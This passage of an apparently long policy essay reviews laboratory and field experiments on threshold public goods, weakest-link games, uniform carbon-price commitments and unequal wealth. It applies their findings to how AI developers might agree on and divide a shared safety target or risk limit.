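| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109.40 | 40% |
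| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124.20 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have raised the share of groups that gave $120 from 30 to 70 per cent, but with ten groups in each condition this difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $22.

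Uncertainty did much less harm in the Australian game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's, where it halved contributions. The games' designs may explain the difference. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the first 100 chips did nothing to reduce the chance of loss, so a group that expected to stay below 100 had little reason to contribute. In the Australian game, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 upwards, so every dollar helped a little. Safety work on AI probably reduces risk gradually, which would make it more like the Australian game, but nobody has tested this on AI developers.

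Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should change countries' payoffs instead of relying on the fear of a natural threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. If a country loses more from these restrictions than it gains from free riding, it will want to join as long as others do. A technical standard can have the same effect if it becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, which happened with rules for oil tankers.

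A limit of 1 per cent on the combined risk from AI would not be a natural threshold either. The world would be almost as safe at 1.1 per cent as at 0.9 per cent, so a company that pushed the total slightly over the limit would do little extra harm. The limit would work like the threshold in these games only if the developers attached a penalty or reward to it.

### Late rewards and interim targets

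Groups also find it harder to reach a target when the reward comes later. Cloos and Greiff describe an experiment in which each player would receive €45 if the group succeeded, but probably not if it failed. When the experimenters promised the money for the next day, 7 of 10 groups reached the target. When they promised it for a week later, 4 of 11 did. In a third condition, the experimenters would instead spend the money on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit people other than the players, and none of the 11 groups succeeded. A company that pays for safety now to prevent a disaster years from now is closer to the third case than to the first.

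Interim targets may help a little. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which groups had to reach one threshold by the middle and another by the end. The first threshold produced a burst of contributions halfway through and modestly raised the chance of reaching the second. Communication can also help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they encouraged cooperative players to keep investing after the group had fallen behind.

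Most threshold games don't let players undo what others have achieved. Cloos and Greiff let players in some groups take money out of the common account as well as put it in. Fewer of those groups reached the target, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### When the lowest effort decides

In all these games, a euro counts the same whoever gives it, and one player can make up for another. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described cases where one player cannot make up for another. He imagined a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along her own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so that dike determines how well everyone is protected. He called this the weakest-link case.

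When a group's protection depends on its weakest contribution, the group can meet a target for the total and still be unprotected. Suppose four households on an island each need a dike 3 metres high, and they agree on a shared total of 12 metres. They could reach it with one dike of 9 metres and three of 1 metre, but a flood of 1.5 metres would still cover the island. A separate target of 3 metres for each household would protect them, and so would a shared target of 3 metres for the lowest dike.

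John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the weakest-link case in 1990 with groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student chose a whole number e<sub>i</sub> from 1 to 7, which stood for her effort, and then learned the lowest number in the group. Her payoff in dollars was

$$\pi_i = 0.60 + 0.20\,\min(e_1,\dots,e_N) - 0.10\,e_i$$

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Free riding brings no gain, because a player who expects the others to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 too. Yet the large groups fell to the lowest number within a few rounds and stayed there.

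Small doubts about each of many players can explain this. In a group of 15, suppose a player thinks each of the other 14 has a 95 per cent chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. The chance that all 14 choose 7 is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent. Choosing 7 then earns her $0.69 on average, slightly less than the $0.70 she is certain to get by choosing 1. With a single, equally reliable partner, choosing 7 would earn her $1.24 on average. When Van Huyck and his colleagues had students play in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

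AI safety would resemble the island if one developer's poorly guarded model could cause a catastrophe regardless of how careful the others were. A shared target for total safety spending would then be useless, since the careful companies could meet it without making the careless one any safer. A shared limit on combined risk would be better, because the careless company's risk could exceed the limit by itself. Individual minimum standards would also be better. If the island is the right comparison, it also helps that there are few frontier developers, because each has fewer others to doubt.

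### When people can protect themselves

The islanders can't escape a flood by building walls around their own houses, but in many real problems people can solve the problem for themselves, as when they buy a car because the buses are poor. Gross and De Dreu (2019) gave players that choice in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*. They recruited 160 people at Leiden University for two experiments, which were played in groups of four.

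Each of the four players received 10 points in each of ten rounds and divided them among a private pool, a public pool and her own savings. After each round, the players saw how the others had divided their points. If the public pool held 160 points at the end, all the players kept their savings. If it fell short, only players whose private pools had reached their own targets kept their savings, and the rest lost everything.

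The public target was always 160, or 40 points each. The private target changed between five blocks of the game, from 80 points down to 40. A player who filled her private pool was safe, while a player who gave to the public pool depended on the others. If she has to choose once and for all between filling the private pool and giving her fair share of 40 to the public one, simple arithmetic gives the chance of public success at which the two are equally good:

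| Cost of the private pool | Savings left after filling it | Savings left after a fair public share | Chance of public success needed to prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 70 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

When the private pool cost 80 points, 80 per cent of players solved the problem together, although 15 per cent still acted alone. When it cost 40 points, 99 per cent solved it alone. On average, groups switched to the public pool only when the private one cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share, or 68 points.

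Over the five blocks, groups could have saved an average of 45 points, more than a quarter of the public pool's cost, by coordinating on that pool. They wasted the most when a private pool cost between 40 and 80 points, because some members filled private pools while others paid into a public one. At 80 points few people chose the private pool, and at 40 it cost the same as sharing, so nothing was lost.

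Gross and De Dreu describe this as a willingness to pay a high premium for self-reliance, but ordinary caution could also explain it. At a private cost of 68 points, sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of public success is above 53 per cent, so a player who thought her group had about an even chance of success would switch at almost exactly the same cost as the groups did. Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that their design can't separate a taste for independence from a fear that the others will fail.

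Selfishness does not explain very well why people invested in the private pool. People who were willing to give up more to help a stranger in a separate task gave somewhat more to the public pool and kept less for themselves, but they were no more or less likely to invest in the private pool. People who had free ridden when the private pool was expensive were no more likely than others to switch to it when it became cheaper.

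In the second experiment, players could punish one another after each round. Each punishment took one point from the punisher and three from the person punished. Punishment often sustains contributions in ordinary public goods games. Here it led more groups to solve the problem together, but it did not reduce free riding and left the groups poorer overall. The most generous contributors mainly punished people who were filling private pools, and those people punished them back. Free riders mostly escaped punishment, perhaps because they still gave more to the public pool than the players filling private pools did.

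Unlike a private pool, an individual risk target does not protect the AI developer that meets it from a catastrophe that another developer causes. A private pool is more like a company's security against the theft of its models, or a country's defences against cyberattacks that use AI. If such defences were cheap and effective, their owners would have less reason to support a joint target, and those who could not afford them might be left to pay for the joint target. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) found that self-reliance crowds out cooperation and increases wealth inequality in groups where some members can do without the public good.

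### Rivalry among people with a common target

AI developers who agreed on a common target would still compete for customers. Two experiments from 2024 offer evidence on whether such rivalry makes a common target harder to reach.

In *Children Sustain Cooperation in a Threshold Public-Goods Game*, Kanngiesser, Sunderarajan and colleagues (2024) studied 240 children aged six to ten in Germany and India. According to IESE Insight, a publication of the business school IESE, the children played in groups of three in Berlin and Pune. Each child had a bottle of water and could give some of it to a thirsty toy animal, which could drink only if the group gave enough. Some children saw only their own results from round to round, while others also saw how the rest of their group had done.

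The comparison had some effect, but most groups kept cooperating at a high level until the end with either kind of feedback. The researchers analysed more than 14,000 remarks that the children made while playing. Children who could see one another's results compared themselves more often, but they also made more effort to coordinate. Seeing each other's results may help people work out who needs to give more, even though it also makes envy possible.

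Kanngiesser and colleagues think the threshold helped by focusing attention on a common goal. This is plausible, but the study compared two kinds of feedback in a game with a threshold. Showing that the threshold made the difference would require a comparison with an otherwise identical game without one. And seeing that someone else has more water is a mild form of rivalry.

*The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games* (Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from Hungary, reports an experiment with 288 participants in 48 groups of six. Each player had 3,000 units, worth about €8, and could give 0, 150 or 300 in each of ten rounds towards a group target of 9,000. In half of the groups, each player kept 50 per cent of their remaining money if the group failed. In the other half, players competed over the share they would keep if the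 group failed. The two with the most money left kept 90 per cent of it, the next two kept 50 per cent and the last two kept 10 per cent.

This rule makes cooperation very risky. Suppose the other five players each give their fair share of 1,500 over the game. Without the competition, a player ends with 1,500 whether she gives her share or gives nothing and the group fails. With the competition, giving nothing makes her the richest player in a failed group, and she keeps 2,700, much more than she would have after paying for the group's success.

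Even so, only 6 of the 144 players in the competitive groups gave nothing throughout, and half of the competitive groups reached the target. Without competition, 75 per cent did. One would expect competition to lower the success rate, but a gap at least this large would appear about 13 or 14 times in 100 if competition had no effect. Half of all the groups in the experiment had to earn their money by counting zeros on a screen, and 75 per cent of them reached the target, compared with 50 per cent of the groups that were given it. The researchers had expected the opposite. With 24 groups on each side of a comparison, they could not establish either effect.

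The two studies are compatible because the Hungarian players could profit from being ahead, while the children could only see who was ahead. AI companies can also profit from being ahead, and their incentives are in one respect worse than the Hungarian players'. A leading company earns more even if no disaster happens, whereas a player's rank affected her pay only after the group had failed.

### Carrying the results over to policy

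The review of 165 sources mentioned earlier, by Lucie Martin, Shane Timmons and Pete Lunn for Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, describes how much such games differ from the problems they model. It is also a working paper. Threshold games were the most common type, with 67 studies. Of all the studies, 92 used only students, and only 17 let players communicate.

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* identifies seven gaps between the games and climate policy, several of which would apply to AI too. In 148 studies, players started with no existing level of cooperation, whereas real parties already know that current efforts are inadequate and may expect little from one another. In 107 studies, players cooperated by giving money, and in only 31 by taking less, as they did in the climate and resource games of 2021. Players also usually all cooperate in the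 same way, by giving tokens or not taking them. In reality, one party may not recognise another's contribution, as could happen if one AI company delayed a model while another spent more on testing.

Most threshold games also treat failure as a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, at a level that players know, whereas climate damage is already occurring and gets worse gradually. Cooperation in a game also may not carry over to the same person's other behaviour. In two studies, people's choices in a game were a poor guide to their donations towards carbon credits.

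The reviewers advise policymakers to check whether a game has the same basic incentives and information as the problem at hand, and then to judge how much any differences matter. By this test, they think threshold games fit treaty negotiations well but fit everyday choices about travel or food much less well.

Whether AI developers reach a common target depends on the terms of their agreement. A promise to keep the world's combined risk below some level is very different from a game in which every player knows exactly how many euros the group needs to reach its target. An agreement that takes effect once a stated number of companies have signed is closer to such a game, because every company can count the signatures.

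## Is one common commitment better than separate pledges?

A separate pledge binds only the party that makes it, whereas under a common commitment, a party that agrees to do more can get the others to do more too. Several economists blame the weakness of climate treaties on separate pledges and want countries to negotiate a common commitment instead. The experiments on this idea took place in a laboratory and at mock United Nations conferences, and none involved AI companies.

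### What a minimum changes

In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, Weitzman (2014) proposed that countries negotiate a single minimum price on carbon emissions instead of a separate emissions limit for each country. A country that argued for a higher price would have to charge its own emitters more, but so would every other country.

Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, call this principle "I will if you will". In their example, ten players have $10 each, and a referee doubles whatever they put in a pot and divides it equally among them. If the referee holds each player to her own pledge, a selfish player pledges nothing, because each dollar brings her back only 20 cents. If the referee instead collects the amount of the lowest pledge from everyone, a player can safely pledge all $10.

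The four-player public goods game shows why a common commitment differs from separate pledges. Each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a player who raises only her own pledge by one unit loses 0.6. If she instead raises a minimum that binds all four, she still contributes one more unit, but the pot grows by four and she gets back 1.6. Every player gains 0.6.

Under the referee's rule, a player's proposal matters only if it is the lowest. In that case she gains by raising it, and otherwise she loses nothing by doing so. In the weakest-link game, a player who chose 7 paid for 7 even when someone else chose 1, whereas under the referee's rule she would pay for only 1.

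The rule fails if one player benefits much less than the rest. Suppose the fourth player gets back only 0.2 for each unit in the pot. When the minimum rises by one unit, she contributes 1 and gets back 0.8, so she loses 0.2 while the others still gain 0.6 each. She will propose zero, and the minimum will be zero for everyone.

The other three could go ahead without her. Each would then gain 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 per unit, and she would gain 0.6 without joining. To get her to join, they would have to pay her at least 0.8, the difference between gaining 0.6 if she stays out and losing 0.2 if she joins. They could afford to, because her joining would raise their combined gain from 0.6 to 1.8.

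A single holdout can do more damage if the others object to being exploited. Cramton and colleagues imagine ten countries, one of which is poor and won't contribute. The other nine each tolerate a different number of defectors, from zero to eight. The poor country's refusal drives out the country that tolerates none, the absence of those two drives out the country that tolerates one, and so on until nobody contributes. Cramton and colleagues concede that a common commitment wouldn't help here unless it included a payment to the poor country.

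### Who sets the level

Real parties also disagree about how high a minimum should be. In a seminar presentation of his paper, Weitzman (2015) worked out which price each country would want. In a simple version, there are N countries of equal size whose emissions respond equally to a carbon price, and country i avoids b<sub>i</sub> dollars of harm for each ton that anyone cuts. Acting alone, it would charge its own emitters b<sub>i</sub> per ton. If the same price applied everywhere, it would want

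$$p_i = N\,b_i$$

because every ton it cut would come with N − 1 tons cut elsewhere. The best price for all the countries together is the sum of their b<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose there are five countries, and a ton of emissions does $2 of harm to one, $5 to each of three others and $8 to the last. They would want common prices of $10, $25, $25, $25 and $40. The best price for the group is $25, which a majority vote would also choose. The lowest-proposal rule would set the price at only $10, but that is still more than any of them would charge alone. If the least affected country suffered only $0.50 of harm per ton, it would want a common price of $2.50. That minimum would have no effect on the other four, which would charge more anyway.

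Majority voting therefore stops the least willing country from holding back the group, provided that the outvoted countries stay. Weitzman calls the voting system a fiction that is useful for comparing proposals. He also asks whether some countries would demand payments before accepting a uniform price. If they did, negotiators would have to bargain over each country's payment as well as the price, which would remove some of the simplicity that makes a single price attractive. He concludes only tentatively that one price would be easier to negotiate than many quantities.

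### Three ways to negotiate

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared the alternatives in a laboratory in Munich. Ockenfels, who co-edited *Global Carbon Pricing*, was testing an idea he had championed, but the researchers registered their plan in advance. The 500 participants played in groups of four for five rounds, with new partners each round. The instructions didn't mention the climate.

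In the main version, the players were unequal:

| | Player A | Player B | Player C | Player D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 200 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Return on each unit that anyone invests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Most she can invest | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Group total at which her returns stop | 340 | 340 | 300 | 300 |

Up to a total of 300, each unit invested brings the group 2.2 units. Beyond that, only A and B benefit, and together they get back less than one unit for each unit invested, so the group does best at a total of 300. Twelve units were worth one euro, and the computer chose one round to pay out.

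In each round, the players first decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals before they committed themselves. Then everyone invested, including the players who had stayed out. Different groups negotiated under different rules:

- With individual commitments, as in the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each participant bound only herself.
- With a complex common commitment, participants negotiated a tailored amount for each of them, and nobody was bound unless all agreed to the same list. Negotiators had attempted something similar for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.
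- With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound all who took part.

If players are selfish and promises are enforceable, theory predicts no investment under individual commitments. Under the uniform rule with four participants, A and B should propose 85 and C and D should propose 75. The lowest proposal, 75, gives the best total. Theory makes no clear prediction for the complex rule, because many lists could hold and each player prefers one in which the others invest more.

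Selfish players also have a reason to stay out of an effective agreement, so it could lose people it needs. If A stays out and the other three bind themselves to invest 80 each, she ends with 200 + 0.4 × 240 = 296 units. If she joins and everyone invests 75, she ends with 245.

The table shows commitments and investments as percentages of the best level for the group, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out.

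| Version and measure | Individual | Complex common | Uniform common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal players, enforced (212 people)** | | | |
| Joined the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Negotiations that reached agreement | All, by design | 43% | All, by design |
| Commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Investment | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Unequal players, not enforced (152 people)** | | | |
| Joined the negotiation | 83% | 89% | 87% |
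| Negotiations that reached agreement | All, by design | Under half | All, by design |
| Commitment | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Investment | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| **Equal players, enforced (136 people)** | | | |
| Joined the negotiation | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| Negotiations that reached agreement | All, by design | About half | All, by design |
| Commitment | 37% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment | 41% | 58% | 57% |

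When players were unequal and there was enforcement, the uniform rule produced almost twice as much investment as either alternative. About as many people joined as under individual commitments, so the temptation to stay out made little difference.

### Why the uniform rule did better

One of the two effects Schmidt and Ockenfels identify is that participants were willing to commit to more when the others had to match them. In the enforced version, participants who joined a uniform negotiation committed to 89 per cent of the best level on average, and to 96 per cent when all four took part. Those who made individual commitments promised 48 per cent.

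The other effect is on the chance of reaching an agreement. When participants in complex negotiations agreed, they committed to 87 per cent, nearly as much as under the uniform rule. But 57 per cent of complex negotiations failed, which brought the average commitment down to 37 per cent. Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, as most participants said afterwards that they had not needed more.

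The comparison is somewhat unfair to the complex rule, because participants who disagreed in a complex negotiation were left with nothing, while those who disagreed in a uniform negotiation were left with the lowest proposal. A complex rule with a fallback might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one.

The games with equal players support the explanation that a uniform rule helps by making agreement easier. When players are equal, an equal split is an obvious solution even in a complex negotiation, and the uniform rule lost its advantage over the complex one. It also attracted fewer participants, possibly because each unit now paid every player 0.55, so even two players could gain from a minimum (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). A player who stayed out could therefore be more confident that the others would go ahead. In the unequal game, a pair that included A or B could not gain this way.

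Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the uniform rule, compared with 11 under individual commitments and 14 under the complex rule. Cramton and colleagues had anticipated this by comparing individual commitments to speed limits that drivers choose for themselves. Enforcing those limits would achieve nothing, because everyone would already be driving at the speed they wanted.

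The commitments in the experiment fit this account. Players who made individual commitments promised 65 per cent when they could break their promises, but only 40 per cent when they had to keep them. Under the uniform rule, enforcement lowered commitments only from 78 to 73 per cent, so it mainly made players deliver what they would have promised anyway. In complex negotiations, there was often no agreement to enforce.

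Even without enforcement, investment under the uniform rule reached 52 per cent, more than either alternative achieved with enforcement. Selfish players would have invested nothing, so many people evidently kept their promises at least partly.

The experiment did not test the minimum rule where it is weakest, because it had no player like the one who gets back only 0.2. Even A and B gained from a higher minimum when all four took part, and the least ambitious proposal was expected to be exactly right for the group. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that among 192 countries some will always be unwilling, and that an agreement set at the level of the least willing country would achieve nothing. They suggest starting with a club of major economies, such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, and bringing in others later through border taxes and financial help.

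### Negotiating face to face

The Munich players negotiated anonymously through computers for three minutes over sums of money. In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) made the comparison in a setting closer to diplomacy. They worked with student associations that simulate United Nations conferences, and held six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland. The 120 delegates each represented a country or the European Union, and had prepared for almost eight hours on average. They received a flat payment, plus a chance to win a cinema voucher for the best position paper.

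Each conference had two committees of ten delegates, assigned at random. One set a non-binding goal for global emissions, and each country that supported the resolution then chose its own binding cut. The other negotiated a uniform carbon price that would bind every country that supported it. To make the outcomes comparable, the researchers told delegates that a price of zero would raise emissions by 40 per cent, $60 would keep them level and $120 would cut them by 40 per cent. Countries that rejected a resolution counted as raising their emissions by 40 per cent.

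The carbon-price committees cut emissions by about 20 per cent on average over 2030 to 2050, compared with about 5 per cent in the others. With only six conferences, this overall difference could be due to chance. The difference for 2050 was statistically significant, but for 2030 both kinds of committee agreed to an increase in emissions of about 8 per cent. The result points in the same direction as the laboratory one, but the evidence is weaker and not fully independent, because Schmidt worked on both experiments.

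Committees with individual commitments agreed on shared, non-binding goals about as ambitious as the carbon-price resolutions, and each party then chose its own contribution. The European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia exceeded the goals they had voted for, while the other six parties fell short. Saudi Arabia voted for reductions but on average chose to increase its emissions.

Hofmann and colleagues had expected the carbon price to deter countries, but 93 per cent of delegates supported it, compared with 80 per cent for the resolutions with individual commitments. The statistical test treats each vote as independent, although the delegates had spent all day trying to persuade one another. Members of the carbon-price agreement would also tax imports from countries outside it, which gave countries a reason to join unrelated to reciprocity.

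The least willing countries could hold the carbon price down without a formal veto, because the others wanted their support. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia offered their votes in exchange for a lower price, and often got one. The researchers, who watched the negotiations, thought the other countries would probably have set a much higher price without these two, especially for 2030.

### Do pledges grow when countries review them?

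The Paris agreement relies on pledge and review, in which each country announces what it will do, and countries later review the results and make new pledges. According to Cramton and colleagues, Japan suggested the method in 1991. Its supporters hope that each review will encourage countries to promise more. Cramton and colleagues predict that countries will promise less, because conditional cooperators cut back when they see others doing little, as in repeated public goods games.

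Barrett and Dannenberg also tested pledge and review in a 2016 laboratory experiment. According to Hofmann and colleagues' summary, pledges did not increase actual contributions over time. Making and reviewing pledges doesn't give players a financial reason to keep them, as knowing the threshold did in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier games.

A common minimum can also stay low when groups set it repeatedly. Hofmann and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm in which everyone had to take part. About 60 per cent of groups raised their minimum over time until it was close to the best level. The other 40 per cent kept it low throughout, perhaps because a reluctant player who can't leave can keep the minimum low for everyone. Letting such players leave would free the rest to aim higher, but it would also lead to some free riding.

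### The case for individual pledges

Individual pledges have an advantage in participation because a country that can choose its own contribution has little reason to refuse. All 197 parties to the UN climate convention signed the Paris agreement. The experimental evidence for this advantage is mixed. Individual commitments attracted more people than the uniform rule when the Munich players were equal, about the same number when they were unequal, and fewer at the mock conferences.

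Pledges can also start before everyone agrees on a formula. The Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for dividing up emission cuts and agreed on none. They ended up with separate commitments ranging from an 8 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase. This was a poor result, but countries willing to cut did not have to wait for the rest. Ian Parry, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, argues in his chapter of *Global Carbon Pricing* that many countries would benefit from pricing carbon on their own, because burning less coal means fewer deaths from air pollution.

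Parry also objects that a uniform price is inefficient when countries differ. Suppose a ton of emissions does $50 of damage to the world's climate, along with $60 of local damage in one country and $10 in another. The best price would be $110 in the first country and $60 in the second. If both agreed on $60, the first would do only what it should do anyway for its own citizens' health, while the second would also be acting for the world's benefit. The same price can require very different sacrifices. Individual pledges could take this into account, although a country could also use its special circumstances as an excuse for a weak pledge.

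Finally, individual pledges let willing participants go further. At the mock conferences, the most ambitious country cut its emissions by almost 55 per cent on average when it chose for itself. With the agreed carbon price, every country's average cut was between 12 and 22 per cent. This is partly because the researchers didn't count the higher prices that the European Union and Japan sometimes announced they would charge.

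Parry prefers a minimum price that countries may exceed, which would combine a common commitment with individual pledges above it. Generous parties might come to treat the minimum as enough. Schmidt and Ockenfels cite evidence that this happens in some circumstances, but also experiments that found little or no such effect. In their own experiment, some players under each of the three rules invested more than they had promised.

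## Who bears the cost of a shared target, and who gets the gains?

A target for a group's total doesn't specify how the members divide it. Suppose four parties start at 25 each and must reach 200 together, as in the first climate game of 2021. They meet the target if each finishes at 50, but also if they finish at 80, 60, 40 and 20, which leaves the last party smaller than when it started.

The Gini coefficient measures the difference between these outcomes by comparing every party with every other. For n parties with values x<sub>i</sub> and an average of x̄,

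$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

If everyone finishes at 50, all the differences are zero and so is G. If they finish at 80, 60, 40 and 20, the differences between the six pairs add up to 200. The formula counts each pair twice, so G = 400 / (2 × 16 × 50) = 0.25.

Separate targets of 50 would rule out the second outcome, because the parties at 40 and 20 would miss theirs. But if 50 is only a minimum, separate targets still allow some inequality. For example, four parties finishing at 50, 50, 50 and 110 would all meet their targets, with a Gini coefficient of 0.17. In the larger climate game of 2021, inequality did rise faster under the shared growth goal.

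Developers with a shared limit on risk would have to divide it too. Suppose three developers' models carry yearly risks of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, and the developers agree to halve the total from 1.2 to 0.6 (ignoring the small overlap between the risks):

| Developer | Risk now | After equal percentage cuts | After equal shares of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
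| C | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Equal shares would make A cut its risk by three quarters while allowing C to double its own. A would probably call equal percentage cuts fair, and C would probably prefer equal shares.

### When some players start out richer

This kind of disagreement can make a group miss a target that all its members want to reach. *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, a 2010 working paper by Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, reports a version of the 2008 threshold game with 240 students in Magdeburg. Each group of six again had €40 per member and had to collect €120, this time with a 50 per cent chance of losing the rest of the money if it failed.

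The experimenters fixed everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, each player gave €2 a round and had €34 left. In the other half, three players gave €4 a round and had €28 left, while three gave nothing and still had €40. The richer players owed their wealth to past free riding, much as industrialised countries owe some of theirs to past emissions. After rounds three and seven, some groups could also make non-binding pledges about how much they intended to give.

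| | Groups that reached €120 without pledges | Groups that reached €120 with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have lowered groups' chances of success and pledges seem to have raised them, but there were few groups. Even if inequality had no effect, a gap as large as that between five successes and two would appear about one time in three.

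Inequality might matter because richer and poorer players would pay different amounts to make the group succeed. After the fixed rounds, every group had raised €36 and needed another €84. With a 50 per cent chance of loss if the group fails, a player who cares only about her average earnings would pay up to half of her remaining money to prevent that. That is €20 for a richer player and €14 for a poorer one. Together the six would pay up to €102, which is more than the €84 they need, so a deal is possible.

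Each pair of one richer and one poorer player has to find €28. If the richer player pays €20 and the poorer one €8, both will have paid €20 over the whole game, but the richer player will be no better off on average than if the group had failed. If each pays €14, they share the remaining burden equally, but the poorer player gains nothing. Any split between these two is acceptable to both, and each side can call the split it prefers fair. Groups with equal wealth would pay at most the same total, €102, but for them €14 each is the obvious split.

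In the successful unequal groups, richer and poorer players each gave €20 on average over the whole game, the split that favours the poorer players. In the groups that kept trying but failed, poorer players gave an average of €21 each, including €12 from the fixed rounds, and richer players gave €16. After the fixed rounds, each pair of one richer and one poorer player contributed about €25 of the €28 it still needed. One group had €110 after nine rounds, and its three poorer players had already given about €22 each. In the last round, those three added €2 in total and the three richer players added €4, so the group missed the target by €4.

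In a questionnaire afterwards, 90 per cent of the poorer players but only 62 per cent of the richer ones agreed that the richer should pay more, a gap that Tavoni and colleagues call a self-serving bias. The journal version, *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), adds that richer players in successful groups signalled early that they were willing to redistribute. If this carries over to AI, a leading developer could help most by committing early to make a sacrifice.

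### When the target is met but the burden is uneven

Unequal groups can also succeed. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) ran 54 games with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, and every group reached the target. The target was again €120, but the chance of loss after a failure was 90 per cent. The six players in each group started with either €40 each or unequal amounts of €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60.

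The table compares what players in the unequal groups gave against three ideas of a fair contribution. It leaves out the two players with €40, who should give €20 under all three.

| Starting money | Average given | Share of starting money | Fair if all end with the same | Fair if all give the same | Fair if all give the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €14 | 71% | €0 | €20 | €10 |
| €30 | €20 | 67% | €10 | €20 | €15 |
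| €50 | €26 | 52% | €30 | €20 | €25 |
| €60 | €28 | 47% | €40 | €20 | €30 |

Vicens and colleagues use equal shares of starting money as their standard, and by that standard the poorest players gave too much and the richest slightly too little. The richest player ended with about €32 and the poorest with about €6. If the standard were equal contributions, the richest players would count as generous. In the groups with unequal starts, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.35, close to the 0.36 that would have resulted if everyone had given €20. It also rose from 0 to 0.18 in the groups with equal starts, because some players gave more than others.

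Two thirds of the participants agreed that contributions should be proportional to starting money. But among those who started with €60, the ones who agreed gave €2.60 a round, while the rest gave €3.05. Support for a fair formula may therefore be a poor predictor of who will contribute under it.

The higher risk may explain why inequality did not stop these groups. With a 90 per cent chance of loss, players should be willing to pay up to 90 per cent of their money, or €216 in total, for a target of €120. The Magdeburg players would have paid at most €102 for the remaining €84. But the Barcelona players also differed in age and background, and their contributions paid for planting trees, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of risk. If risk is the explanation, developers might accept an uneven division if they all believed a catastrophe was likely, but might fail to agree on any division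 if they thought it unlikely.

*Inequality and cooperation in social networks* reports that unequal starting wealth promoted cooperation in games played on networks, where people cooperated more with the rich than with the poor. AI companies might likewise be more willing to cooperate with a leading developer than with a struggling one, which would help an agreement among the leaders more than one that included all developers.

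### Members who can manage alone

A rich member has more bargaining power if it can do without the group. Gross and colleagues studied this in 50 groups of four, using a game like the one with private and public pools described earlier. The public pool cost 180 units. A private pool cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 units, and in some cases was not available. In half of the groups, each player received 90 units a round, while in the other half, two players received 120 and two received 60.

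When there were no private pools, 78 per cent of groups filled the public one, and inequality made no clear difference. When a private pool cost 65 units, a richer player could fill it and keep 55, but a poorer player couldn't afford it. The two poorer players had only 120 units between them, so they needed at least 60 more from the richer two to fill the public pool.

Richer players often gave nothing to the public pool. When they withdrew, poorer players tended to give more, especially if only richer players could afford private pools. Gross and colleagues suggest that richer players also used the private pools to put pressure on the others. How much richer players gave depended largely on how much they valued other people's welfare, which the researchers had measured in a separate task.

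When a private pool cost 45 units, 93 per cent of players in the equal groups protected themselves and no group filled the public pool. In the unequal groups, 55 per cent of players protected themselves and 26 per cent of the groups filled the public pool, so at least about a fifth of players must have lost their savings. The wealth gap between richer and poorer players grew as private pools became cheaper.

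The players could also vote to let an outsider decide for the group, which would have narrowed the wealth gap considerably. Among the poorer players, 51 per cent voted for an outsider, compared with 37 per cent of the richer players, and only 30 per cent of the group votes reached the necessary majority. A joint testing institute for AI models could meet similar resistance, because a leading developer with its own safety teams would need it less than a small developer would.

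### Donating the winnings

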